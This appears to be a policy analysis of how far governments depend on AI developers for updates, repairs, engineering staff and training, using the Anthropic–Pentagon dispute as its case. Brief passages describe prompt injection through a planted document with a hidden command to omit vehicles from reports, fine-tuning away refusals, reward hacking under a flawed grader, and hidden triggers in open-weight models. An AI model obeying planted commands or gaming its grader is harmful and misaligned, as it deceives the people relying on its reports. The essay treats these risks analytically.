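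Suppose a model mistranslates messages in a regional dialect. The operator could first add an instruction about commonly confused words. If that isn't enough, a contractor could connect a glossary that the software uses to look up unfamiliar terms and add their meanings to the prompt. The next option is to fine-tune the model on several thousand messages translated by linguists. If the model still fails, perhaps because its pretraining data contained almost none of the dialect, the agency may have to wait for a new version or use a different model for this work.

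Fine-tuning is the most powerful repair the holder can make itself, and it can weaken refusals as well as improve skills. But training a model hard on one task can make it worse at others, so somebody has to test the altered copy before people rely on it. If a contractor hosts the weights, its agreement with the developer may not allow fine-tuning. The improvement also doesn't carry over to a new version, so the agency has to fine-tune again when one arrives, and may find that its old examples no longer help. A customer that has altered its model heavily therefore gains less from each new version than one that uses the model as delivered.

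The serving software is easier to repair than the weights because it is ordinary code. A fault that slows or crashes the model may need only a small patch, which the contractor can test and install without changing the weights. A holder with the source code can write that patch itself; otherwise, it may need the developer for software repairs as well as new versions.

Deep faults can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. For example, a model may obey commands hidden in the documents it reads. An enemy who knew this could plant a document with a hidden command to leave certain vehicles out of the model's reports. The holder can reduce the danger by limiting which documents the model reads and what it can do without a person's approval, but these limits also make the model less useful. Making the model itself more resistant requires further training, which the developer would probably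 have to do if the weakness is large and general.

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare partly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. If he was right, the Pentagon could have won the contract dispute and still lacked a suitable model. It would have needed a later, more reliable version from Anthropic or another developer.

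On March 5, a week after the ban, Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost, with "continuing support from our engineers", for as long as the transition required and the government permitted. The offer covered new models and help with the ones already installed. Anthropic needed the Pentagon's consent for both, because the Pentagon decided which models entered its network and which engineers could work on them.

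## How quickly does a model without updates fall behind?

A frozen model falls behind because its abilities stay fixed while other models improve. It also goes out of date as events happen that its training data doesn't cover, attackers learn its weaknesses, and its holder replaces the computers and software it runs with.

A model that falls behind newer models can still do its old work. If it could summarise an intercepted radio message in 2026, it can summarise the same message in 2028. But it may do that work worse if it goes out of date, for instance because the messages now mention equipment that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Falling behind is much easier to measure than going out of date, because developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

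### How fast the best models improve

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2026 Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026.

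Progress in 2026 may have been faster than this trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the leading models in April, scored 159, so the best score rose by about 15 points in less than seven months. Some of that rise could come from a change in how the index is calculated, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new method on November 4.

Another measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI reported the perplexity of its models on its own code after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, analysed these figures, which cover 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven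 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that frozen models now fall behind seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. That stage can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The sudden improvement may also partly reflect OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, as LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*.

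The ECI shows no matching break in its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic was late to a change OpenAI had already been through. OpenAI's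 progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did so about a year later. If so, growth in the best score across all developers has sped up only once. Fourteen points a year is a reasonable figure to calculate with, but the true pace could be twice that.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

A government that stops getting updates can download an open-weight model instead. How much it loses therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

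*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged closed models by 177 days.

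These lags change from week to week. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October Kimi scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions are secret. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. A government's own work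 is more like a private benchmark, since no developer has been able to tune a model for it.

The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two slightly older models were four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi may lag further in cybersecurity than in general because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

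### A model frozen at 174

Suppose a government has a copy of a model that scores 174, level with the best in the world, and the developer then stops updating it. The best closed models continue to improve by 14 points a year, and open-weight models stay three months behind.

| Months since the last update | Developer's newest version | Frozen model | Best open-weight model | New version's lead over the frozen model | New version's lead over the best free alternative |
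|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 174 | 170.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 177.5 | 174 | 174 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 181 | 174 | 177.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 188 | 174 | 184.5 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 202 | 174 | 198.5 | 28 | 3.5 |

For the first three months without updates, the government's best free alternative to the developer's newest model is the one it already has, and the newest model's lead grows to 3.5 points. Open-weight models then catch up with the government's frozen model and keep improving as fast as the developer's, so the lead over the best free alternative stays at 3.5 points. After two years the frozen model is 28 points behind, but this gives the developer no extra leverage because the government can switch to an open-weight model.

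A government might have even less time before free models match the one it uses. In the earlier example of the Pentagon's deadline, a new model went into use on a closed network 80 days after its public release. Open-weight models would match it less than two weeks later, although the government would have to test and install them too.

Nobody charges for an open-weight model's weights, but running the model still takes hardware. Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 35 chips on the same assumptions as the earlier one-trillion-weight example. The government also has to keep switching models to stay only 3.5 points behind. If it switched once a year, it would be 17.5 points behind just before each switch.

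### How firm is the figure of 3.5 points?

The lead of 3.5 points is the yearly pace multiplied by the lag, or 14 × ¼. If the pace doubled and the lag stayed at three months, the lead would double. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports a recent trend of 29 points a year on METR's graph of Anthropic's models, which uses a variant of the ECI. At that pace, with the same lag, the lead would be a little over 7 points.

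The three-month lag comes from Artificial Analysis's index and the pace from Epoch's, so the calculation mixes two scales. Epoch has also measured the lag on its own index and found a longer one, which is worse for a government without updates. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It would be six if the open-weight model had to score higher, a condition closer to Raschka's test. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

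With a gap of 8 points, open-weight models would take about seven months to match the frozen model, and the new version's lead would then level off at 8 points. On private benchmarks, the lag of eight to ten months implies a lead of 9 to 12 points. So 3.5 points is near the low end of what the evidence supports, and a developer could plausibly offer a lead two or three times as large. In each case, the lead stops growing within a year.

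Closed developers' lead over open-weight developers stops growing only if open-weight developers improve as quickly. Suppose that closed developers use their own unreleased models to speed up their research and reach 28 points a year, while open-weight models keep improving by 14. The lead would widen by 14 points every year, and the original developer's leverage could grow with it, unless a rival closed developer was equally good.

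Open-weight developers might also stop publishing weights. Alibaba, a Chinese company that has released many open-weight models, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. If others did the same, the best open-weight model would stop improving too.

### When an old model is good enough

A lead in points is a poor guide to how useful a new version would be. The ECI is a statistical scale whose spacing depends on modelling choices, so a rise from 170 to 174 may not be as useful to a customer as one from 160 to 164. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In November 2026 Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for employees.

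For many tasks, a model only needs to be good enough. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort incoming documents by subject, and a score of 160 is enough to do this reliably. The frozen model, at 174, already does it well, and a model at 188 would hardly do better. If the agency needed nothing else, a new version would give the developer no leverage, however old the frozen model became.

Suppose the agency also wants a model to check the accounts of a large weapons programme, a task that requires a score of 176. The frozen model can't do this. Improving at 14 points a year, the best closed models can do it after about seven weeks, and open-weight models can do it about three months later. The developer can charge for this ability, or attach conditions to it, only during those three months. To keep its leverage, it has to keep producing models that can do valuable new things.

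The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes an AI market in which the cost of a task falls steeply once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that customers will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. Government offices have a lot of this kind of work.

The pace of improvement also varies by task. Epoch tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration and found no sign of it in one, which came from a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under these conditions. An agency whose tasks differ as much from what developers train for might gain little from a new version, even one with a much higher ECI score.

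An old model that is good enough may still be expensive to run. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A frozen model's calculations per word stay the same, so its holder saves money only when chips or serving software improve. If an agency spends $13 million a year running one, a new model might do the same work a year later for $1 million.

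Actual savings could be very different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate that prices at a fixed level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. An agency with a closed network has already bought its chips, so a model that is cheaper to run would mainly let it serve more users with them. It could get much of this benefit from a cheap open-weight model, which limits what the original developer can demand for a cheaper version of its own.

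### When an adversary has a newer model

A model that was good enough against an adversary last year may not be now, because the adversary's model has improved. Cyber defence is the clearest case. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user.

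Anyone, including criminals, can download GLM-5.3. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that AI is also shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

An agency might defend government networks with a model that was among the best at this work when the developer stopped supplying updates. If the lag in cybersecurity stays at six to seven months, attackers with free models will catch up with the agency in about that time and then overtake it. The agency could download the same models, but that would only bring it level with criminals, and it would still trail a foreign state that had the newest closed models. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI,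 judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lead of a few months could therefore be worth enough to the agency that it would pay for updates or accept restrictions on use.

As the lag between open-weight and closed models shrinks, governments get a better substitute for closed models, and attackers get better tools. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A government might therefore depend less on closed-model developers for office work but more for defence.

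### Knowledge, defences and equipment

Benchmark scores do not show how quickly a frozen model goes out of date, because most benchmarks are fixed sets of problems and the same model would do about as well on them in 2028 as in 2026. Estimates of how quickly a model becomes outdated in a government's own work have to rely mainly on knowledge of how models function.

Two years after its training text ends, a model without updates lacks information about the elections, new weapons and changes of command since then, and it may present old facts as current. Connecting it to up-to-date documents helps when the software can identify what to look up, but helps less when an outdated assumption affects an answer without anyone noticing. For instance, such a model asked to identify a drone from a description may choose the closest type in its training data and never search for one that entered service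 last year.

Defences can fail more suddenly. A hidden command that works on a frozen model is likely to keep working, and an enemy may be able to practise on a commercial model from the same family. A developer that explains how its latest model resists an attack might also reveal what works against older models, much as the Firefox fixes revealed flaws in browsers that users had not yet updated. The comparison is loose, because a model's weakness is harder to locate than a flaw in ordinary code.

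A frozen model still needs new chips when the old ones wear out, and somebody has to adapt the serving software to them, which may require the developer's help if the source code is private. A contractor may also redesign the platform around newer models and stop testing it with the old one. A frozen model could therefore run for years with little trouble and then need months of engineering work when the agency replaces its computers. The agency could instead switch at that point to a current model from any supplier, with more recent knowledge and software made for the new chips.

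## Can a government do the developer's engineering work itself?

A well-staffed government computing centre can run a model that someone else has trained, but no public body has announced a model of its own as good as the newest Claude or GPT. Most of the work that developers' engineers do for customers is closer to running a model than to training one, and for this work governments lack staff more than they lack secret knowledge. To manage without new versions from a developer, a government would have to do the harder work of producing a better model itself.

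### What developers sell besides the model

In June 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which offered agencies its most capable models in secure settings, custom models for national security "on a limited basis", hands-on support and information about what the company planned next (OpenAI, 2025). The program's first contract was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million to test uses such as improving military health care, examining purchasing data and defending networks.

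Advance notice of what a new model can do can save a customer a lot of work. Suppose an agency plans to spend six months building software that splits long reports because its model can't read them whole. If it knows that the next version can, it may drop the project. Developers also show agencies what a new model does. In April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defence practitioners, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

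Hands-on support can include placing an engineer at the customer's site. When OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would send engineers to help with its models and ensure their safety. Engineers on a classified network need security clearances, so an agency that loses one can't quickly hire a replacement on the open market. On-site engineers also learn which databases are unreliable and which instructions confuse the model. The agency loses that knowledge when they leave, unless one of its own staff has worked alongside them.

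Some of what developers provide to governments is very cheap. OpenAI's *AI that meets the needs of government* offers American public bodies free ChatGPT licences, instead of charging $15 per user a month, and halves usage costs for eligible organisations. An official seeking money for an in-house service has to compete with that offer, though the price could rise when the agreement ends.

A contract can stop a developer from withdrawing its engineers during a dispute. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard defence purchasing rules oblige a supplier to keep working diligently while a dispute is pending. But OpenAI's 2025 pilot was an "other transaction", a type of agreement largely outside those rules, so the Pentagon would have to negotiate such a duty. Even a supplier that has to keep working might send its less able engineers.

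### Running a model and connecting it

Engineers who run a model install the weights and serving software, keep the chips busy, and replace failed parts without interrupting the service. A few people can do this for a small office, but it gets harder as the number of users grows. More than two million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

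Suppose each user made 20 requests that week and each answer was 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) long. The platform would have produced 40 billion tokens, or about 66,000 a second. Most people work at similar hours, so the peak might be 330,000 a second. If a group of 40 chips running a very large model can produce 20,000 tokens a second, the Pentagon would need 17 such groups, or 680 chips, and the US government owns supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips.

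The Energy Department's laboratories run those supercomputers, and one of them, Argonne, already serves open-weight models to its researchers. Military staff have run open-weight models too. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched a chatbot built on them, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, and the Army built another, CamoGPT. The Air Force retired NIPRGPT at the end of 2025, weeks after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. The military had staff who could run models, but it wanted better models than the ones they were running.

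Connecting a model to data and tools is ordinary software work, and there is much more of it. An engineer who links a model to a personnel database has to decide which records each user may see, write the code that fetches them, keep a log, and test what happens when the model requests the wrong person's record. This work has to be repeated for each database. It requires knowledge of the agency as well as of software, so if the agency has its own engineers, the developer's engineers have no great advantage over them.

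The Pentagon still has much of this engineering work to do. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no interface for other programs, so it couldn't work inside an email inbox or support agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). This is one person's estimate, and others may have had more access, since the platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. The Pentagon could add these missing features without a new model.

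Doing this work in-house reduces a developer's leverage mainly by making it easier for an agency to switch to a rival. An agency whose own staff wrote the software connecting the model to its systems can adapt that software to a rival's model. If the developer's engineers wrote it, the agency first has to work out what they did.

### Who would do the work?

The Pentagon set up the GenAI.mil task force to get more of its staff using the platform. An Army captain and an Air Force captain lead the task force, which places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

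The task force belongs to what was until recently the Chief Digital and AI Office, which also signed the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. DefenseScoop reported that in 2025 the office sought exemptions from a hiring freeze and abolished its chief technology officer's directorate (*Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*). The office's head left that December to work on a missile defence programme, and DefenseScoop (2025) described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff.

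The office also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense when the Pentagon moved it under the research and engineering branch. Its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped it work faster. It is now called the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites a source who said that several senior posts were unfilled and that the officer running the Maven programme had left less than four months after her appointment became public. The Pentagon would not confirm this. It has not disclosed how many engineers remain, so the turnover is better evidence of lost experience than of how much work the office can do.

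Civilian agencies are short of staff too. Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) reports a survey of 189 chief data officers and other data leaders, whose teams prepare government data for AI. About 40 per cent had lost six or more employees in the previous year. Nearly 60 per cent of the chief data officers had five or fewer staff, and the share with at least eleven had halved to 14 per cent. Contractor numbers had also fallen.

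Government pay makes it hard to recruit specialists. Salaries on the main federal pay scale stop just short of $200,000. The US Tech Force, a hiring scheme announced by the Office of Personnel Management in December 2025, aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years each, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Those salaries can attract good software engineers, who could connect many databases. The same pay will not attract many people who have led the training of a leading model. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

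The same administration closed 18F, a team of federal software specialists, nine months before it announced the Tech Force. People on two-year terms also leave around the time they have learned how an agency's systems work.

### Testing a model and repairing it

Governments have made more progress with testing. Testers try a model on realistic tasks, look for ways around its restrictions, and judge whether a failure would matter in real use. This requires experts in the subject as well as in AI, but far less computing power than training.

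Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can recruit people for this work. The institute's predecessor received £100 million from the government in 2023, and the institute has since had a budget of about £66 million a year. It has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, and it recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use.

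The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started smaller. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The Pentagon has its own testers and contractors, but it has been slow to staff oversight. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, the month of the ultimatum to Anthropic, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

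Testers can find a fault they cannot repair, as happened when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. To repair such a fault, engineers have to collect the refused prompts, reproduce the refusals, and find out whether the model, a separate filter or the platform's settings caused each one. They can then adjust the filter for approved users or move those users to a version with different training. Finally, they have to check that the model still refuses dangerous requests from everyone else.

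The CDC's scientists could best judge which requests were legitimate, but the agency did not hold the weights, so it needed Anthropic and its partners to do the rest of the repair. This took some time. In its contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved", according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

With the weights, the CDC could have tried to fine-tune the refusals away. Researchers have greatly weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning on a hundred examples or fewer. The CDC would then have had to verify for itself that the altered model gave sound answers about outbreaks, and keep the model away from anyone who might misuse it.

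### Fine-tuning and larger post-training

A small fine-tuning job takes little computing time, although linguists might need months to prepare the data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. Suppose an agency has 5,000 translated messages of 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, for a total of 15 million tokens. A model with 70 billion weights would then need 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. One modern chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in less than four and a half hours. In practice the job would finish sooner, because it takes several chips to hold the model.

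The agency also needs permission to do this work. Trope writes that the rights the Pentagon usually obtains cover the data needed to operate and maintain a system and to train its users, but not the data needed to upgrade it. The Pentagon used to buy upgrades from the original manufacturer, which then had exclusive control of the work. Contractors' control of technical data for the F-35 fighter has caused similar problems. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers get broader rights in AI systems. Most open-weight licences already allow fine-tuning.

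Larger post-training is much harder. In reinforcement learning, engineers assemble thousands of tasks and a way to grade each answer automatically. The model attempts every task many times, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a flawed grader rewards intelligence summaries for mentioning every important name, the model may learn to list the names and explain nothing. The engineers then have to notice this, change the grader and repeat the run, using perhaps thousands of chips each time.

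A government has real classified tasks and analysts who can tell good answers from bad ones, both of which developers lack. But it has fewer people than developers do who know how to turn these into a training run that works.

The best public expertise is outside government departments. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, post-trains its own models and publishes the data and methods. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised the institute $152 million, including $75 million of public money. A government could hire such a group or copy its methods, but closed developers don't publish their methods.

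Post-training can add a great deal to a model's skill, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) reports that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, and concludes that a government no longer needs enormous pretraining runs to get a leading model. But if more of a model's skill comes from post-training, a government also depends more on the part of the process that developers keep to themselves.

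### Training a model from the start

A Swiss public project has carried out the whole process. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion pieces of text in more than a thousand languages, and published the weights, the methods and the means to reconstruct the data. By the rule of thumb, training the largest version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

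Apertus gave Switzerland a model that no foreign company can withdraw and a team with experience training one. Its makers designed it for openness, legal compliance and languages such as Romansh, and it was never nearly as capable as the best closed models. A Swiss ministry could use Apertus to translate a form, but for difficult programming it would get much worse results than with those closed models.

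Training a frontier model takes less computing than many outsiders assumed. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 16 times the figure for Apertus. The table shows roughly how long some public supercomputers would need for 10²⁶ operations if each did nothing else. It assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, and twice that for the newer chips in Solstice, a machine the US Energy Department announced in October 2025.

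| Public supercomputer | AI chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 | 3 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 17 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 9 months |
| Solstice, Argonne (as announced) | 100,000 | 2 weeks |

At $2 an hour for each of the older chips, the run would cost about $140 million. Many governments could afford that. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, though mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

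The US government's largest project of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's computers and scientific data with AI. The department has 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Few of the staff have trained large language models, but many know how to keep a calculation running for weeks on thousands of chips.

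So far, the mission relies on the companies whose work it might replace. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When the government broke with Anthropic in early 2026, the department's nuclear security agency sent the company stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models.

### Is know-how scarcer than computing power?

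A government that spent $140 million on 10²⁶ operations would be unlikely to get a model as good as Anthropic's. The 10²⁶ figure covers most Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that it includes post-training, but a reply there points out that Mythos and Fable, the most capable models, could still have used more.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the company is right, a public laboratory using published methods would need more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps several times more, to match the same Claude model.

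Developers find better methods through experiments, which also need chips. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $140 million training run would be about 1.4 per cent of that. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, which a government laboratory would do on a smaller scale, but it also pays for the experiments Anthropic uses to work out how to do the final run. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced just over $320 million of AI investments for the Genesis Mission, about as much as Anthropic spent every three days in that quarter.

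Grogan cites a reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1 to refute the idea that only rich companies can build such models. This figure, the best-known evidence that training is cheap, comes from DeepSeek's report on R1's underlying model. It covers only the final training run and explicitly excludes earlier research and trials. A government could avoid some of that earlier cost by copying DeepSeek's published method, but newer models have since overtaken the one it would be copying.

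Small experiments may also mislead a laboratory about which methods are worth using. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A public laboratory that could afford only small tests might reject such a method.

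Anthropic's secrecy suggests that it considers its methods valuable. It told METR that it had redacted evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When it released Mythos Preview, it credited the improvements it could identify to human researchers but withheld the details because they were "research-sensitive", according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

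Secrecy hasn't kept other developers far behind, however. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far less money than Anthropic, publish models only months behind the best. Methods spread as researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a competent team can rediscover some of the rest. But Moonshot and Z.ai had built several generations of models before they got that close. A government starting now would have to assemble a similar team and keep it busy and well paid for years.

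Know-how is therefore scarcer than chips for a rich government that wants to train one good model. For a government that wants to keep up with the frontier, the two are hard to separate, because it needs chips to acquire the know-how. The computing power needed keeps rising. Epoch AI reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a public supercomputer that is impressive when it opens may be ordinary two years later.

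### Can AI supply the missing engineers?

Developers now use AI to do much of this work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* cites Anthropic's report that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts, and that a typical engineer there merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The amount of useful work may not have grown as much as the number of lines. But an agency with five engineers would benefit greatly from even a small part of such a gain, especially when connecting databases and repairing serving software. A frozen model on a closed network can help with these jobs for as long as it runs.

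It is less clear that AI would help a government catch up in training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in AI software depends on research labour and computing for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Suppose a public laboratory has a tenth of a developer's labour and a tenth of its computing, and so progresses a tenth as fast. If AI did enough research to make the laboratory's labour equal to the developer's, the laboratory's pace would rise only to 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent of the developer's, because it would still have a tenth of the computing. If AI instead multiplied the labour on both sides by ten, both would progress about 3.5 times as fast, and the laboratory would stay at a tenth of the developer's pace.

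METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration in research to AI, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for growth in computing for experiments. The smaller AI's share, the less a government can gain by giving AI to a team with few chips.

The developer can also use its own best models before anyone else, including ones it has not released. A public laboratory would have to use either the versions on sale, whose terms usually forbid customers from using them to build competing models, or an open-weight model that is some months older. AI should therefore make it much easier for governments to train a model as good as today's, but it may not help them match the best model available when they finish.

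### Starting from an open-weight model

A government can avoid most of this effort by starting with an open-weight model and post-training it. Grogan argues that such models suit states well, because a government that holds the weights "commands the capability on its own terms" and no supplier can withdraw the model. The government could buy its own chips, train the model on classified tasks and keep the results, all without telling anyone.

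Grogan also claims that open-weight models now match commercial ones on most tasks. That may be true of routine office work, but the best open-weight models were still months behind in 2026 measurements. Good post-training could make up some of the difference on an agency's own tasks, though it would probably do less for general reasoning, on which closed developers spend far more.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, as Grogan acknowledges. A model on an isolated network can't send secrets to Beijing, but its training may have given it a political slant or a hidden response to some cue. The slant is the easier problem. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions censored in China. Publishing the weights does not reveal a hidden response. A defence ministry may therefore prefer an American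 open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo and accept a longer lag, though some European governments have worries about American models too.

The government would also still rely on somebody else for the next model release. But a company such as Moonshot gets much less leverage from this than a closed developer would. A company that publishes its weights to everyone cannot easily withhold them from one ministry, and it may not know that the ministry uses them.

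An in-house version of an open-weight model can be useful to a government even if a rival developer's model is a better fallback. In the earlier example, a government-built model was worth 90 but cost 15. If starting from open weights cut that cost to 4, the in-house option would be worth a net 86, just below the rival's 87, so the developer's leverage would stay at 13. But if the rival also refused to supply the government, the government could fall back on its own model instead of the frozen one at 80. Losing the new version, worth 100, would then leave it 14 worse off instead of 20.

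## How easily can a government switch to another developer?

A government that loses one developer will usually try another before training its own model. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude on its classified networks with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others between March and October 2026, during a war with Iran.

The Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude but had working copies throughout the switch, so it could move its systems one at a time and always had a model to use. Switching would be much more disruptive if a developer cut off access to a model it provided over the internet.

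### Seven months to replace Claude

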